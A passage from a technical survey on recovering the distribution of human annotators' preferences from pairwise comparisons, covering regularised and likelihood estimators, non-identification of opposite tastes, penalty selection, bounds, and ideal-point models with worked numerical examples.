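where L takes a derivative of f. On a one-dimensional grid, a natural choice is the sum of (θᵣ₋₁ − 2θᵣ + θᵣ₊₁)², which is zero when the shares lie on a straight line. With second derivatives, the filter for the logistic problem becomes s²/(s² + αω⁴). The penalty barely touches broad features and cuts off fine ones more sharply. With α = 10⁻⁵, for example, the filter keeps 77% of the signal at ω = 2 and 0.3% at ω = 3. This suits tastes that vary gradually across the population. If annotators really do fall into a few sharp types, it will smear them together.

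Dunker and colleagues allow either kind of penalty, but they combine it with the likelihood instead of squared errors. They tested the method on simulated numerical outcomes from a population with two peaks, using a grid of 361 points. When the feature varied only between −0.8 and 0.8, going from 500 to 10,000 observations cut the method's average squared error by 61%. The same increase cut the error of a competing kernel method by 12%, even though they used the true density to choose its amount of smoothing. With an unbounded feature, the kernel method was more accurate. Real response pairs have bounded gaps, so the result for the bounded feature is more relevant, though annotators' choices carry less information than the numerical outcomes in these tests.

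### Components that leave no trace in the data

If a component has singular value s = 0, its filter is also zero, so the estimate takes that component entirely from f₀. Reducing α or collecting more answers does not change this.

In the familiar population, 60% of annotators are at b and 40% are at −b. Suppose the method uses the grid {−b, 0, b} and the plain squared penalty, and q, m and p are the estimated shares at −b, 0 and b. The comparisons determine only the difference p − q, which is 0.2. As α goes to zero, the estimate approaches the population with the smallest q² + m² + p² among those that fit. Substituting p = q + 0.2 and m = 0.8 − 2q and setting the derivative to zero gives 12q = 2.8, so the estimate is about 23% at −b, 33% at 0 and 43% at b.

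Every other population with the same P gives the same estimate, including the one with 20% at b and 80% indifferent. The estimate is unique and changes little from one sample to the next, but it matches neither population. With 100,000 answers on the pair where x'b = 1.5, a 95% confidence interval for the share at −b would run from about 22.8% to 23.8%. It would miss the true share of 40% because it accounts for sampling error but not for bias, which doesn't shrink with more answers.

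The estimated share of indifferent annotators is one third for any dataset and any α, unless the margin between the two camps exceeds two thirds. A developer might therefore report that a third of annotators don't care about length or caution, even though the estimate doesn't depend on their answers within that range.

Changing the reference changes the estimate. All three rows below fit the data perfectly as α goes to zero.

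| Reference f₀ | Estimate at −b | Estimate at 0 | Estimate at b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 23% | 33% | 43% |
| Everyone indifferent | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Half at −b, half at b | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The third row is correct here only because the reference happened to be right about indifference. If 80% of annotators had been indifferent, the second row would have been correct. A roughness penalty doesn't avoid the problem, because on this grid it gives the same estimate as equal shares.

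The choice of grid also matters. Suppose the analyst extends the grid on both sides with more multiples of b, and the data include enough different gaps to determine everything comparisons can determine. The estimates below use the plain penalty, with α going to zero.

| Points on the grid | Estimate at −b | Estimate at b | Estimate at each other point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 43% | 33% |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
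| 9 | 1% | 21% | 11% |
| 21 | 0% | 20% | 4% |

An opposing camp that contains 40% of annotators disappears from the estimate as the grid gets finer, because the penalty spreads annotators as evenly as the 20-percentage-point margin allows. With 21 grid points, the estimate is a version of the alternative population that Gautier and Kitamura construct in their proof.

Babii and Florens take a more favourable view of estimates like these. They split the unknown function into a part that the operator erases and a part orthogonal to it, and prove that the Tikhonov estimate with f₀ = 0 converges to the second part, which they call the best approximation to the truth. They argue that a lack of identification often does little harm because the erased part may be small or zero. This is reasonable for some of the regression problems they study. For annotators with single answers, however, the erased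 part is zero only if f is a constant plus an odd function. Every pair of opposite tastes, b and −b, would then need to have the same combined density f(b) + f(−b), and there is no reason to expect this of real people.

Some features of the estimate are still trustworthy. In every row of both tables, b leads −b by 20 percentage points, so the average weights are right too. An analyst can find which features depend on the reference by refitting with a very different f₀ and a small α. Features that change a lot need better data or an outside assumption. This check alone can't distinguish between the two obstacles, because a component with a tiny but non-zero s will also change unless α is smaller than s².

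The analyst can add an identifying assumption by changing the grid. If they believe that nobody has weights −b and remove that type, the data alone determine the remaining shares. These shares can still be wrong, as they are for the 60–40 population, but they depend on an explicit claim about annotators that others can dispute. Using a penalty also involves an assumption about these annotators, but it is implicit in f₀ and the grid spacing.

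If an assumption makes f unique, f₀ influences the estimate only temporarily. In the logistic problem with a common weight on accuracy, two analysts with different references will eventually agree if each lowers α slowly enough as the data improve, though this may take an impractical number of comparisons.

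## Choosing the penalty, and the main alternatives to it

The best penalty strength α depends on how noisy the measured shares are and how smooth f is. Analysts rarely know either, so they choose α from the data, usually with the discrepancy principle, cross-validation or the balancing principle.

### The discrepancy principle

Vladimir Morozov proposed this rule in the 1960s. The analyst raises α until the misfit ‖Af̂ − P̂‖ reaches τδ, where δ is the size of the error in the measured shares and τ is a safety factor slightly above 1. A smaller misfit would mean fitting the noise in the shares.

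The rule needs δ. With yes-or-no answers, δ can be computed from the fit, since an answer with probability P has variance P(1 − P), but the rule can then fail completely. Suppose the reference distribution is symmetric, such as equal shares on a grid that includes −b whenever it includes b. With a very large α, the model predicts 50% for every pair. Each answer, coded as 1 or 0, differs from that prediction by exactly ½, so the average squared error is 0.25. The noise level computed from the fit is 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.25. The misfit therefore satisfies the rule, and the analyst selects the largest available α regardless of what the annotators answered.

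Repeated answers on the same pair solve this problem, because their spread measures the noise without any model. But the discrepancy principle can still accept a much smoother estimate than the data justify. With four answers on each of 10,000 pairs, about the size of MultiPref, fitted shares can be wrong by about 3 percentage points before the extra misfit can be distinguished from chance variation. A model with five parameters, fitted to the same 40,000 answers, would typically be wrong by only 0.6 points. Pooling pairs with nearly equal feature differences before computing the misfit reduces the risk of oversmoothing.

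### Cross-validation

Cross-validation can choose α without knowing the noise level. The analyst splits the comparisons into, say, ten parts. For each candidate α, they fit f to nine parts and predict the answers in the tenth, repeating this until every part has been held out once. They then pick the α with the best average prediction score. All answers about a pair should go in the same part, so that the model is never tested on a pair it was trained on.

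The cross-validation score measures how well an estimate predicts choices, not how close it is to f. Estimates that imply the same choices get the same score, however different they are. Cross-validation therefore can't be used to choose the reference f₀ or the grid, although both changed the estimated size of the opposing camp in the earlier examples.

If f is identified but the problem is ill-posed, errors in f affect the score, but often only slightly. Suppose a developer uses held-out answers to compare the single broad group of annotators with the two narrower groups, at a length gap of 100 words. They would need about 12 million answers, all at the most informative accuracy gap, for the difference in scores to be twice its sampling error. With far fewer answers, many values of α score almost equally well, and which one scores best is a matter of chance.

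Li and colleagues report that cross-validation reliably chose the cap on the size of the weights in their simulations. They judged this by the error in predicted choice probabilities, so the result doesn't show that cross-validation would find a good estimate of f.

### The balancing principle

The balancing principle, also called Lepskii's principle, compares estimates of f with one another. The analyst computes estimates f₁, f₂, …, f_m with increasing penalties α₁ < α₂ < … < α_m, and a bound Ψᵢ on the noise in each. For Tikhonov regularisation, Ψᵢ can be δ/(2√αᵢ). They then choose the largest j for which

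‖fᵢ − f_j‖ ≤ 4Ψᵢ for every i < j.

If the bias in f_j is no larger than its noise bound, the errors in fᵢ and f_j are each at most 2Ψᵢ, so the inequality holds. If the inequality fails, the bias in f_j must exceed its noise bound, and the analyst should use a smaller penalty.

This rule requires a noise bound but no knowledge of how smooth f is. Dunker and colleagues prove that, for their penalised likelihood with numerical outcomes, it does only a logarithmic factor worse than choosing α with full knowledge of the smoothness. They concede that cross-validation might be more accurate, but prefer this rule because it takes much less computation. Trying 20 penalties takes 20 fits, rather than the 200 needed for ten-part cross-validation. However, the rule worked poorly when they used it to set the smoothing in a competing kernel method.

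With binary answers, a noise bound is easy to find because no answer has a variance above ¼. But the error bound δ/(2√α) covers the worst case, in which all the noise is in the pattern that inversion amplifies most, so using it to choose α tends to smooth too much. The analyst can do better by computing the variance of the estimate at each α.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. Every estimate equals f₀ in patterns that do not affect the data, so the estimates agree there however wrong f₀ is. The same can happen with patterns that affect the data only slightly. For the two narrow groups at a 100-word gap, α = 10⁻⁴ and α = 10⁻⁸ both gave a single peak where the true density has a dip.

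### Estimators that don't assume logistic noise

Tikhonov regularisation is one of several ways to stabilise the estimate. The series estimator of Gautier and Kitamura drops high-frequency waves instead of shrinking them, and an analyst can compute it from a formula without any optimisation. It estimates the distribution of the direction of the weights and the random shock together, in these steps:

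1. Add a constant 1 to each feature difference and rescale the result to length 1, so that comparison i becomes a direction xᵢ.
2. Estimate the density of these directions on the half-sphere, and raise any value below a chosen floor to that floor.
3. For each odd frequency n up to a cut-off, and each direction b, average (2yᵢ − 1)Cₙ(xᵢ'b) over the answers, after dividing each term by the density from step 2. Here yᵢ is 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and Cₙ is a polynomial that acts as a wave on the sphere. On a circle, it is the cosine of n times the angle between xᵢ and b.
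4. Divide each average by the factor by which the hemispherical transform shrinks that wave. Multiply by known constants and by a weight that tapers off near the cut-off, then add up the results. The sum estimates the odd part of f.
5. Double this estimate where it is positive and set it to zero elsewhere.

Step 5 relies on the assumption that no two annotators have opposite tastes. Dividing by the density in step 3 stops common kinds of comparison from dominating, but it gives rare kinds so much weight that the floor is needed to limit their influence.

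In the 500-choice simulations mentioned earlier, Gautier and Kitamura kept only frequencies 1, 3 and 5. They set this cut-off themselves and left a data-driven choice to later work. The paper shows just one simulated sample for each of its two populations.

Gautier and Le Pennec build the estimate from needlets, small wave packets that are each concentrated around one point on the sphere and cover one band of frequencies. The analyst estimates the coefficient of each needlet and sets it to zero unless it exceeds a threshold based on its own estimated standard error. The estimate can then keep fine detail around a sharp peak while staying smooth elsewhere, which a single cut-off can't do. The analyst still has to set one constant in the threshold. Gautier and Le Pennec used 4 because it worked in practice, although their theory calls for slightly more.

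In their simulations with two separate groups, the largest error anywhere in the density averaged 86% of its highest peak with 1,000 choices and 29% with 10,000. With a single peak, the figures were 42% and 17%. The method's theory assumes the analyst knows the distribution of feature differences.

Gautier and Le Pennec also weaken the half-space condition, requiring only that f(b) and f(−b) are never both positive. Three narrow camps spaced evenly around a circle satisfy this because no camp lies opposite another, even though no half-circle contains all three.

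In *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients*, Gu and Koenker (2018) object that the series estimator has several tuning parameters that seem hard to select. Their alternative has none. They set the coefficient on one feature to 1 for everyone and find the distribution of the remaining coefficients, including the shock, that makes the recorded answers most probable. With two remaining coefficients, each person is a point on a plane. Each comparison defines a line across the plane, and the answer shows which side of the line the person is on. The lines cut the plane into cells, and the likelihood depends only on the share of people in each cell. In an example with five answers, only three cells can receive any people, and the best fit puts half the population in one of them and half in another.

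Finding the best shares is a convex problem, so an optimiser can't get stuck at an inferior solution. But listing the cells takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 comparisons can create 500,501 cells with two coefficients and about 167 million with three. The answers also don't show where people are within a cell. Gu and Koenker prove that the estimate converges to the true distribution if the features vary without limit, but they don't give a rate. In simulations with one coefficient, the estimate put people at far fewer points than there were observations, although the true distribution was a smooth bell curve.

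### Estimators that use logistic noise

Maximum likelihood also works with the logit. A penalised version for annotators would minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log P(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − P(xᵢ))] + αR(f),

where R is a penalty. Besides the squared size and roughness of f, Dunker and colleagues suggest the entropy penalty ∫ f log f, which discourages concentrated distributions. The likelihood puts more weight than squared error on lopsided pairs. An error of one percentage point costs about 13 times as much on a pair where 98% of annotators agree as on an evenly split one, so the likelihood makes better use of rare dissenting answers.

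In the bounded-feature simulations from the previous section, Dunker and colleagues chose α with the balancing principle. The competing kernel method was more accurate with 500 and 1,000 observations, but the penalised likelihood was more accurate from 1,500 upwards, and its average squared error was 42% lower at 10,000.

Without a penalty, the best-fitting choice probabilities for the recorded pairs are unique, but more than one distribution may produce them. Li and colleagues note that some best-fitting distribution always has at most n + 1 types of annotator for n answers, if the analyst caps the size of the weights. Their algorithm starts with many random types, then alternates between adjusting each type's weights to improve the likelihood and finding the best share of annotators for each type. They prove that with enough types it reaches the highest possible likelihood. Their simulations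 measure how well it predicts choices, not how well it recovers f.

Fixing the list of types in advance makes the problem easier, because only their shares remain to be estimated. *Approximate nonparametric maximum likelihood inference for mixture models via convex optimization* (2016) takes this approach using the likelihood. Bajari, Fox and Ryan used squared errors instead in 2007, in an early version of the fixed-grid method described in the previous section. In two simulation experiments, Heiss and colleagues found that adding a squared penalty recovered the types and their shares more accurately. The main limit is the number of features, since with ten possible weights on each, three features give 1,000 types and five give 100,000.

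A finite-type mixture avoids a large grid by assuming a small number of types, K, and estimating both their weights and their shares. Analysts usually fit it by expectation–maximisation (EM), which repeats two steps:

1. For each answer, calculate the probability that it came from each type, given the current weights and shares.
2. Set each type's share to its average probability, and refit its weights by a logistic regression that counts each answer in proportion to the probability that it came from that type.

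Suppose the current types are b and −b, with shares of 60% and 40%. On the necklace pair, an annotator who picks the longer response has an 87% chance of being type b, and one who picks the shorter has a 25% chance. Averaging these chances over all annotators gives 60% again, so the shares do not change.

EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can stop at a local optimum. *Convex Latent Effect Logit Model via Sparse and Low-rank Decomposition* (2021) warns that this can make the estimated mixing distribution unstable. The standard remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the run with the highest likelihood.

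That remedy doesn't help with opposite tastes. With three types at −b, 0 and b, EM would stay at either the 60–40 population or the mostly indifferent one if started there, because both fit perfectly. When restarts reach different likelihoods, the analyst can discard the worse results as local optima, but when they reach the same likelihood with different distributions, the data provide no basis for choosing between them. Chidambaram and colleagues base EM-DPO, a training method for language models, on the same algorithm.

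Li and colleagues prove that a finite mixture is unique if no type is indifferent and no two types are exact opposites, even when the rival distributions may have infinitely many types. This holds because comparisons determine the differences between f(b) and f(−b). Without opposites or indifference, the absolute values of these differences add up to 100%, so any rival with the same differences has no annotators left to place on other types.

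| Method | Main assumptions | What the user chooses | Computation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated series | No opposite tastes; very wide feature gaps | Cut-off, taper and floor | A formula | A known rate, if the cut-off suits the smoothness of f |
| Needlet thresholding | As above, with a known distribution of gaps | Threshold constant | A formula and a threshold | Nearly the best possible rate without knowing the smoothness |
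| Unpenalised likelihood, unknown noise | One weight fixed at 1; unlimited gaps | Nothing | Convex, but with a huge number of cells | Converges to f, with no stated rate |
| Unpenalised likelihood, logistic noise | Bounded weights | Cap on the weights | Moving types and reweighting them | Near-1/n squared error for choice shares |
| Penalised likelihood or least squares on a grid | Logistic noise; f identified | α, penalty and grid | Convex | Depends on the grid and penalty |
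| Finite types with EM | Logistic noise; few types, with no opposites or indifference | K and starting points | Repeated logistic regressions | Likelihood never falls, but may stop at a local optimum |

### Why ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. It accounts for sampling noise but is only reliable when bias is negligible. Regularisation introduces bias deliberately, and a well-chosen α makes the bias and the noise similar in size. The interval contains the true value only 83% of the time if the bias equals one standard error, and 48% of the time if it equals two. Refitting the model to resampled answers, as in the bootstrap, doesn't fix this, because each refit uses the same penalty and reference.

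One remedy is undersmoothing, which means regularising less than would minimise the total error, so that noise dominates bias. Gautier and Kitamura prove that, in large samples, their estimate is then approximately normal around the true value at any point where f is positive. This justifies ordinary confidence intervals, but they are wider, and an analyst who doesn't know how smooth f is can't check that the bias is small enough. Undersmoothing is rarely practical for the logistic problem, because each extra unit of frequency multiplies the noise by about 23.

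Undersmoothing also can't remove bias in the part of f that the comparisons don't determine. For that part, an analyst can report the range of values compatible with the annotators' answers.

### Bounds on what the population could be

In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) calculate such ranges for populations in which each person ranks a fixed list of options. They assume the analyst knows how often people choose each option from every possible menu, and show that even this isn't enough to determine how common each ranking is when there are four or more options.

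For example, suppose half of one population ranks four options A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half ranks them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Both populations have the same choice frequencies for every menu. They differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, so the missing information is again how tastes are linked.

The share of people who choose an option is the sum of the shares who hold each ranking that leads to that choice. These sums are linear constraints on the ranking shares, so Sher and colleagues can use linear programming to find the smallest and largest share of people who could hold any given ranking.

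The method carries over to annotators on a grid, because P is also a weighted sum of the types' shares. To bound the share who dislike length, the analyst finds the smallest and largest possible total of θᵣ over the types with a negative weight on length, subject to

|Σᵣ θᵣσ(xₖ'βᵣ) − P̂(xₖ)| ≤ εₖ for every pair k, with every θᵣ ≥ 0 and Σᵣ θᵣ = 1.

The allowance εₖ covers sampling error. It should be large enough for all the constraints to hold simultaneously with 95% probability, so it must exceed the usual margin for a single pair.

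The table applies this to the 60–40 population, with possible types −b, 0 and b, and 100,000 answers on the pair where x'b = 1.5. The Tikhonov estimates use equal shares as the reference, with α close to zero.

| Quantity | True value | 95% interval from Tikhonov | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at −b | 40% | 22.8% to 23.8% | 0% to 40.5% |
| Share at b | 60% | 42.8% to 43.8% | 19% to 60.5% |
| Share indifferent | 0% | 33.3% exactly | 0% to 81% |
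| Share at b minus share at −b | 20% | 19% to 21% | 19% to 21% |

The bounds are wide for the quantities that comparisons can't determine and narrow for the margin, which they can.

Outside knowledge can narrow the bounds. If a survey showed that at most 30% of annotators were indifferent, and the margin were exactly 20 points, the share at −b would lie between 25% and 40%. Readers who doubt the survey can remove that constraint and see how much the conclusion depends on it.

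Bounds also account for ill-posedness. If the developer knows each choice share at a 100-word gap to within half a percentage point, the data fit both of the earlier populations, the one with a single broad group and the one with two narrower groups. About 35% of annotators in the single-group population have a length weight between 0.75 and 1.25, compared with 16% in the two-group population, so the bounds on that share must include both figures.

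To tell non-identification from ill-posedness, the analyst can replace the measured shares with those from a fitted model and set every εₖ to zero. Any range that remains is due to non-identification, and more answers on the same pairs won't narrow it. The rest of the original range comes from sampling error magnified by ill-posedness, and more answers will reduce it. A grid that leaves out possible types can make the bounds too narrow, so the analyst should add types until the bounds stop widening.

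## Recovery from a fixed set of responses

Most of the uniqueness theorems assume that features vary continuously across comparisons. But a developer may have only a handful of responses and ask each annotator to compare one pair. In *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Tatli, Chen and Korlakai Vinayak (2024) work out what a developer can learn about the population from such answers. They replace linear rewards with a model in which people can want a moderate amount of a feature.

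### Ideal points and regions

In the ideal-point model, each response is a point in a space whose axes are the features. Each annotator is also a point, u, which marks the response they would like best, and they choose whichever of two responses is closer to u. *Ranking patterns of unfolding models of codimension one* (2010) traces the model to Coombs's work in psychometrics. *As you like it* (2018) points out that each feature has an ideal level in this model, so someone can prefer 300 words to both 100 and 800, whereas under linear rewards someone who likes length always wants more of it.

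With two features, the annotators who are equally far from two responses lie on the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining the responses. With more features, this bisector is a hyperplane. It separates the annotators who choose one response from those who choose the other.

A set of m responses has m(m−1)/2 pairs, and their midpoint hyperplanes cut the space into regions. Annotators in the same region rank all the responses in the same order, so no comparison among these responses can distinguish those annotators. A developer can therefore recover at most the share of annotators in each region, not the full density f.

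Let p be the list of these shares, and let q list the share choosing each response in each pair. Then

Mp = q,

where M has a column for every region and two rows for every pair, one for each side of its hyperplane. An entry is 1 if the region lies on that side and 0 otherwise. If the people who prefer response A to response B occupy regions 1, 2 and 5, one of the equations is p₁ + p₂ + p₅ = q_AB. The researchers' earlier version of the study, *Learning Preference Distributions From Pairwise Comparisons*, assumes that the developer asks about every pair. The 2024 version allows any selection of pairs.

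### One feature

With a single feature, p is identified up to a set of intervals. Suppose four answers to the necklace question have 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, and each annotator prefers the answer closer to their ideal length. The midpoints of the six pairs are 150, 250, 300, 450, 500 and 600 words. If 30% of annotators choose the 100-word answer over the 400-word one, then 30% have an ideal length below 250 words. If 35% choose the 200-word answer over the 400-word one, then 35% have an ideal length below 300 words, so 5% are between 250 and 300. Together, the six pairs give the share of annotators in each of the seven intervals, but not how their ideal lengths are distributed within an interval.

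Subtraction magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 annotators for each pair, the 95% margin on that 5% is about 4 percentage points. Narrowing an interval reduces the number of people in it but not the error, so the error grows relative to the estimate.

Tatli and colleagues give an error bound for this case, but it is too small because the proof treats the combined error in all the shares as if it were the error in one. Suppose 100 midpoints divide the population into equal groups, and each pair has n annotators, where n is large. The total variation error, which is the share of annotators who would have to move for the estimate to match the truth, is typically about 22/√n, but the published bound at 95% confidence is 15/√n. Correcting the proof multiplies the bound by √(2N), where N is the number of pairs. The error still goes to zero as n grows.

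*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) also finds that pairwise comparisons are enough when everyone's preferences peak somewhere along one known axis, but notes that analysts rarely know the axis in advance.

### Two or more features

Suppose one pair of responses differs only in length, another differs only in caution, and annotators split 50–50 on both. The two midlines cross and make four regions. Half of the annotators might want long, cautious responses and half short, incautious ones, or half might want long, incautious responses and half short, cautious ones. Both populations would give the same answers, so the comparisons again don't reveal how preferences for length and caution are related. Tatli and colleagues show that the same ambiguity arises wherever two hyperplanes cross.

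The rank of M, its number of independent equations, determines how much is missing, and it equals m(m−1)/2 + 1. The two rows for each pair sum to a row of ones, so M has at most one independent row per pair, plus the row of ones. These rows are all independent because each hyperplane separates two neighbouring regions that lie on the same side of every other hyperplane, and only that hyperplane's row distinguishes them.

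Good and Tideman proved a theorem in 1977 that gives the largest possible number of regions. *Perpendicular dissections of space* (Zaslavsky, 2010) explains that the theorem arose from a model of voters who prefer the candidate closest to them on the issues. *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) gives the formulas for this table.

| Responses | Pairs | Independent equations | Regions, one feature | Regions, two features | Regions, three features |
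|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 46 | 96 |
| 10 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 916 | 10,366 |

With one feature, there are as many equations as unknowns, but with two features and four responses, there are 7 equations for up to 18 unknowns. This leaves up to 11 independent ways to change p without changing any answer.

The 11 come from the points where the midlines cross. If the responses are A, B, C and D, the A–B midline crosses the C–D midline at one point, and the other two ways of pairing the responses give two more such crossings. If the first crossing is closer to A and B than to C and D, the surrounding regions have the rankings ABCD, BACD, ABDC and BADC. Moving 5% of annotators out of each of ABCD and BADC, and 5% into each of the other two, leaves all six choice shares unchanged. Sher and colleagues' populations from the previous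 section differ by this kind of swap. Each crossing of this type allows one such change, so together they account for three of the 11.

The other eight come from points equally far from three responses. The midlines for A–B, A–C and B–C meet at one such point, with six regions around it, one for each ranking of the three. A population split evenly between opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, is evenly divided on all three pairs, so it looks the same as one split evenly between BAC and CAB. Each meeting point allows two independent changes to the population that leave the comparisons unchanged, and four responses have four such points.

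The counts change for special arrangements of the responses. For example, if the four responses form a square, two pairs of midlines coincide, which leaves four lines, eight regions and only 5 independent equations.

The distribution p can be unique if most regions are empty, but not if more than N + 1 contain annotators, because another distribution then always fits. With N + 1 or fewer, uniqueness depends on which regions they are. Two camps that disagree about only one pair are recoverable, because unanimous answers to every other pair rule out all the other regions. But in a three-line example from Tatli and colleagues, two equal-sized camps disagree about two pairs, and two other camps would give the same answer shares. Their general condition for uniqueness is that q lies inside a simplicial face of the set of all possible answer shares. A simplicial face is a part of the set's boundary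 where each point is a mixture of that part's corners in only one way. In practice, unanimous answers must rule out some regions, and a single careless answer can break that unanimity.

### Smoothing across neighbouring regions

To choose among the distributions that fit, Tatli and colleagues assume that nearby regions have similar concentrations of people. They minimise

‖Mp − q̂‖² + α p'Lp,

where q̂ is the list of measured shares, every entry of p is at least zero, and the entries add up to one. The matrix L is a graph Laplacian, which turns differences between connected points into a penalty. Here the points are regions, and

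p'Lp = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (pᵢ/vᵢ − pⱼ/vⱼ)²,

where vᵢ is region i's share of the total area or volume, inside a box that keeps it finite. The weight wᵢⱼ is ½ for neighbours, whose occupants disagree about one pair, ¼ for regions that disagree about two pairs, and so on. This is Tikhonov regularisation with a roughness penalty, since p'Lp is a sum of squared differences in density.

The paper's main text gives a slightly different formula, which compares pᵢ with pⱼ and then divides by vᵢvⱼ. That formula favours equal numbers of people in every region, whatever the region's size, whereas the density version favours an even spread across the space. The paper's error bound relies on the density version.

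The penalty gives a unique estimate, but only by filling in what the answers don't determine. In the example with length and caution, if the four regions have equal areas, the estimate puts 25% of annotators in each region, for both populations and any positive α. An analyst would conclude that the two tastes are unrelated, when in each population one perfectly predicts the other.

### What the error bound guarantees

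With probability at least 1 − δ, Tatli and colleagues prove that the total variation error is at most

(√K/2) × (α‖L‖/s) × ‖p − v‖ + (NK/√2) × (1/s) × √(ln(4N/δ)/(2n)).

Here K is the number of regions, N the number of pairs, and n the number of annotators per pair. ‖L‖ is the largest eigenvalue of L, and s is the smallest eigenvalue of M'M + αL.

The first term bounds the bias and is small if the true distribution p is close to v, the even spread that the penalty favours. The earlier version of the study lacked the factor ‖p − v‖, so its bound didn't shrink as p approached v. The second term bounds the effect of sampling error and shrinks like 1/√n. It is larger when s is small, because the estimate then depends on directions that the answers and the penalty barely constrain. For four responses, 18 regions, 10,000 annotators per pair and 95% confidence, the second term is about 1.34/s. Since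 total variation can't exceed 1, the bound is informative in this case only if s is above 1.34.

Raising α can increase s, but the first term has a floor. With two or more features, some change z of length 1 satisfies Mz = 0, meaning that it doesn't affect any answer. Therefore

s ≤ z'(M'M + αL)z = α z'Lz ≤ α‖L‖,

and α‖L‖/s is at least 1. The first term is then at least (√K/2)‖p − v‖, which is never less than the total variation distance between p and v. So a developer who ignored every answer and simply reported v would have an error no larger than this bound. The estimate may do much better than that in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

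This floor comes from non-identification, so it doesn't depend on n or α.

### Bounds on each region

Tatli and colleagues also bound each region's share without a penalty. The upper bound is the smallest choice share among the sides that contain the region. For the lower bound, they take the choice share of each of these sides and subtract the upper bounds of all the other regions on that side. The lower bound is the largest of these differences, or zero if they are all negative.

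If 70% of annotators choose the longer response in one pair and 60% choose the more cautious response in another, then between 30% and 60% must be on the longer response's side of the first midline and the more cautious response's side of the second. These limits are exact because a population could reach either one.

The paper's bounds can be too wide with more hyperplanes, although it describes them as tight in general. Suppose three midpoints on a line divide annotators into four equal groups. By subtraction, the second group contains exactly 25% of annotators, but the formula gives a range of 25% to 50%. The linear programming method from the previous section would return 25%, because it uses all the equations together.

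Sampling error loosens the lower bound more than the upper bound. With five pairs and 10,000 annotators for each, the allowance for sampling error at 95% confidence raises the upper bound by 1.7 percentage points. The formula for the lower bound multiplies this allowance by one more than the number of regions on the side, so the lower bound for a side with eight regions falls by about 16 points.

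The bounds still limit the share of people whose favourite is a given response. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which studies how to train language models in proportion to the groups in a population, adds up the bounds over all the regions where that response ranks first. The share can't exceed the response's lowest win rate. If a response wins 80%, 65% and 40% of comparisons against three rivals, it is the favourite of at most 40% of annotators.

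### Simulations, colours, shoes and films

In their main simulations, Tatli and colleagues placed five responses at random in a space from −1 to 1 on each axis. They drew annotators from a uniform distribution, a bell curve, or a mixture of two or three bell curves. With one feature, they varied the number of annotators per pair from 100 to 100,000, and the error fell as they added more.

Their theory assumes noise-free answers, so they also simulated errors. One version flipped 1% of answers at random. Another made errors more likely when the two responses were almost equally far from the annotator, but this noise was very mild. Even when the distances differed by just 0.01, answers were wrong only 0.7% of the time in the main setting and 4.7% of the time in the noisiest. These simulations therefore provide little evidence about annotators with the amount of logistic noise considered in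 earlier sections.

The first real dataset contains the choices of 48 people who compared every pair of 37 colours. The researchers placed the colours and people on a single axis, picked five colours, and sampled between 100 and 100,000 people for the ten pairs those colours form. The larger samples include the same 48 people many times, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover the distribution of those people, not of a wider population.

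For the second, 6,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared five shoes. Each worker answered all ten pairs, plus five repeats, taking a median of 2.6 seconds per question. The researchers estimated the true distribution from all the answers of a fifth of the workers, then tried to recover it from one answer from each of the others. The earlier version of the study used only 100 workers for this estimate.

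This experiment assumes the ideal-point model. The researchers assigned each worker to the region that matched the most of that worker's answers, and divided the worker between regions if there was a tie. Five shoes have 120 possible rankings, but at most 46 of them are possible under the model with two features, so a worker with any other ranking was still assigned to one of the 46. The two features came from a network trained to sort greyscale photographs into types of shoe, and may have little to do with why people like a shoe. Agreement between the two estimates would show that single answers can reproduce the workers' places in this two-feature space, but not that the space describes their tastes.

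The third experiment used reviewers' ratings of 13 superhero films to create answers to nine pairs, with 50 reviewers for each pair. The researchers counted equal ratings as a vote for the film on the left. The estimate put 46%, 31%, 16% and 7% of reviewers in four regions and nobody in the other 17. The data are too limited to show that there are four kinds of film fan. Nine pairs supply at most 10 independent equations for the 21 regions, and with 50 reviewers the margin of error on an evenly split pair is about 14 percentage points. The estimate also couldn't be checked against a true distribution, because each reviewer supplied only one answer.

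### Why opposite tastes don't cancel everywhere

Under linear rewards, the preferences of annotators with weights b and −b cancel on every pair. With ideal points, opposing preferences can cancel on some pairs but not others. If half of annotators want 100 words and half want 300, they split 50–50 between responses of those lengths, but all of them prefer 300 words to 700.

Canal, Mason and colleagues, in *One for All*, write the comparison in a form that explains the difference. With ordinary distances, an annotator prefers response i to response j when

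2u'(xᵢ − xⱼ) > ‖xᵢ‖² − ‖xⱼ‖²,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the responses' features. In the noise-free linear model, the right-hand side is zero, so every dividing hyperplane passes through the origin and puts b and −b on opposite sides. Here the right-hand side depends on the responses, so the hyperplane can be anywhere.

The same formula shows that an ideal-point reward is a linear reward with one extra feature, ‖x‖², on which every annotator has a weight of −1. This is the common-weight condition from earlier. The model therefore excludes any annotator's exact opposite, who would have a weight of +1 and prefer responses far from some point.

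If every response has the same ‖x‖, all the midpoint hyperplanes pass through the origin, and annotators at u and −u again cancel on every pair. This happens when developers rescale embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts inside a model, to length 1, as they often do. A developer who wants to use ideal points should therefore keep the embeddings' original differences in length, or choose features whose vectors vary in length.

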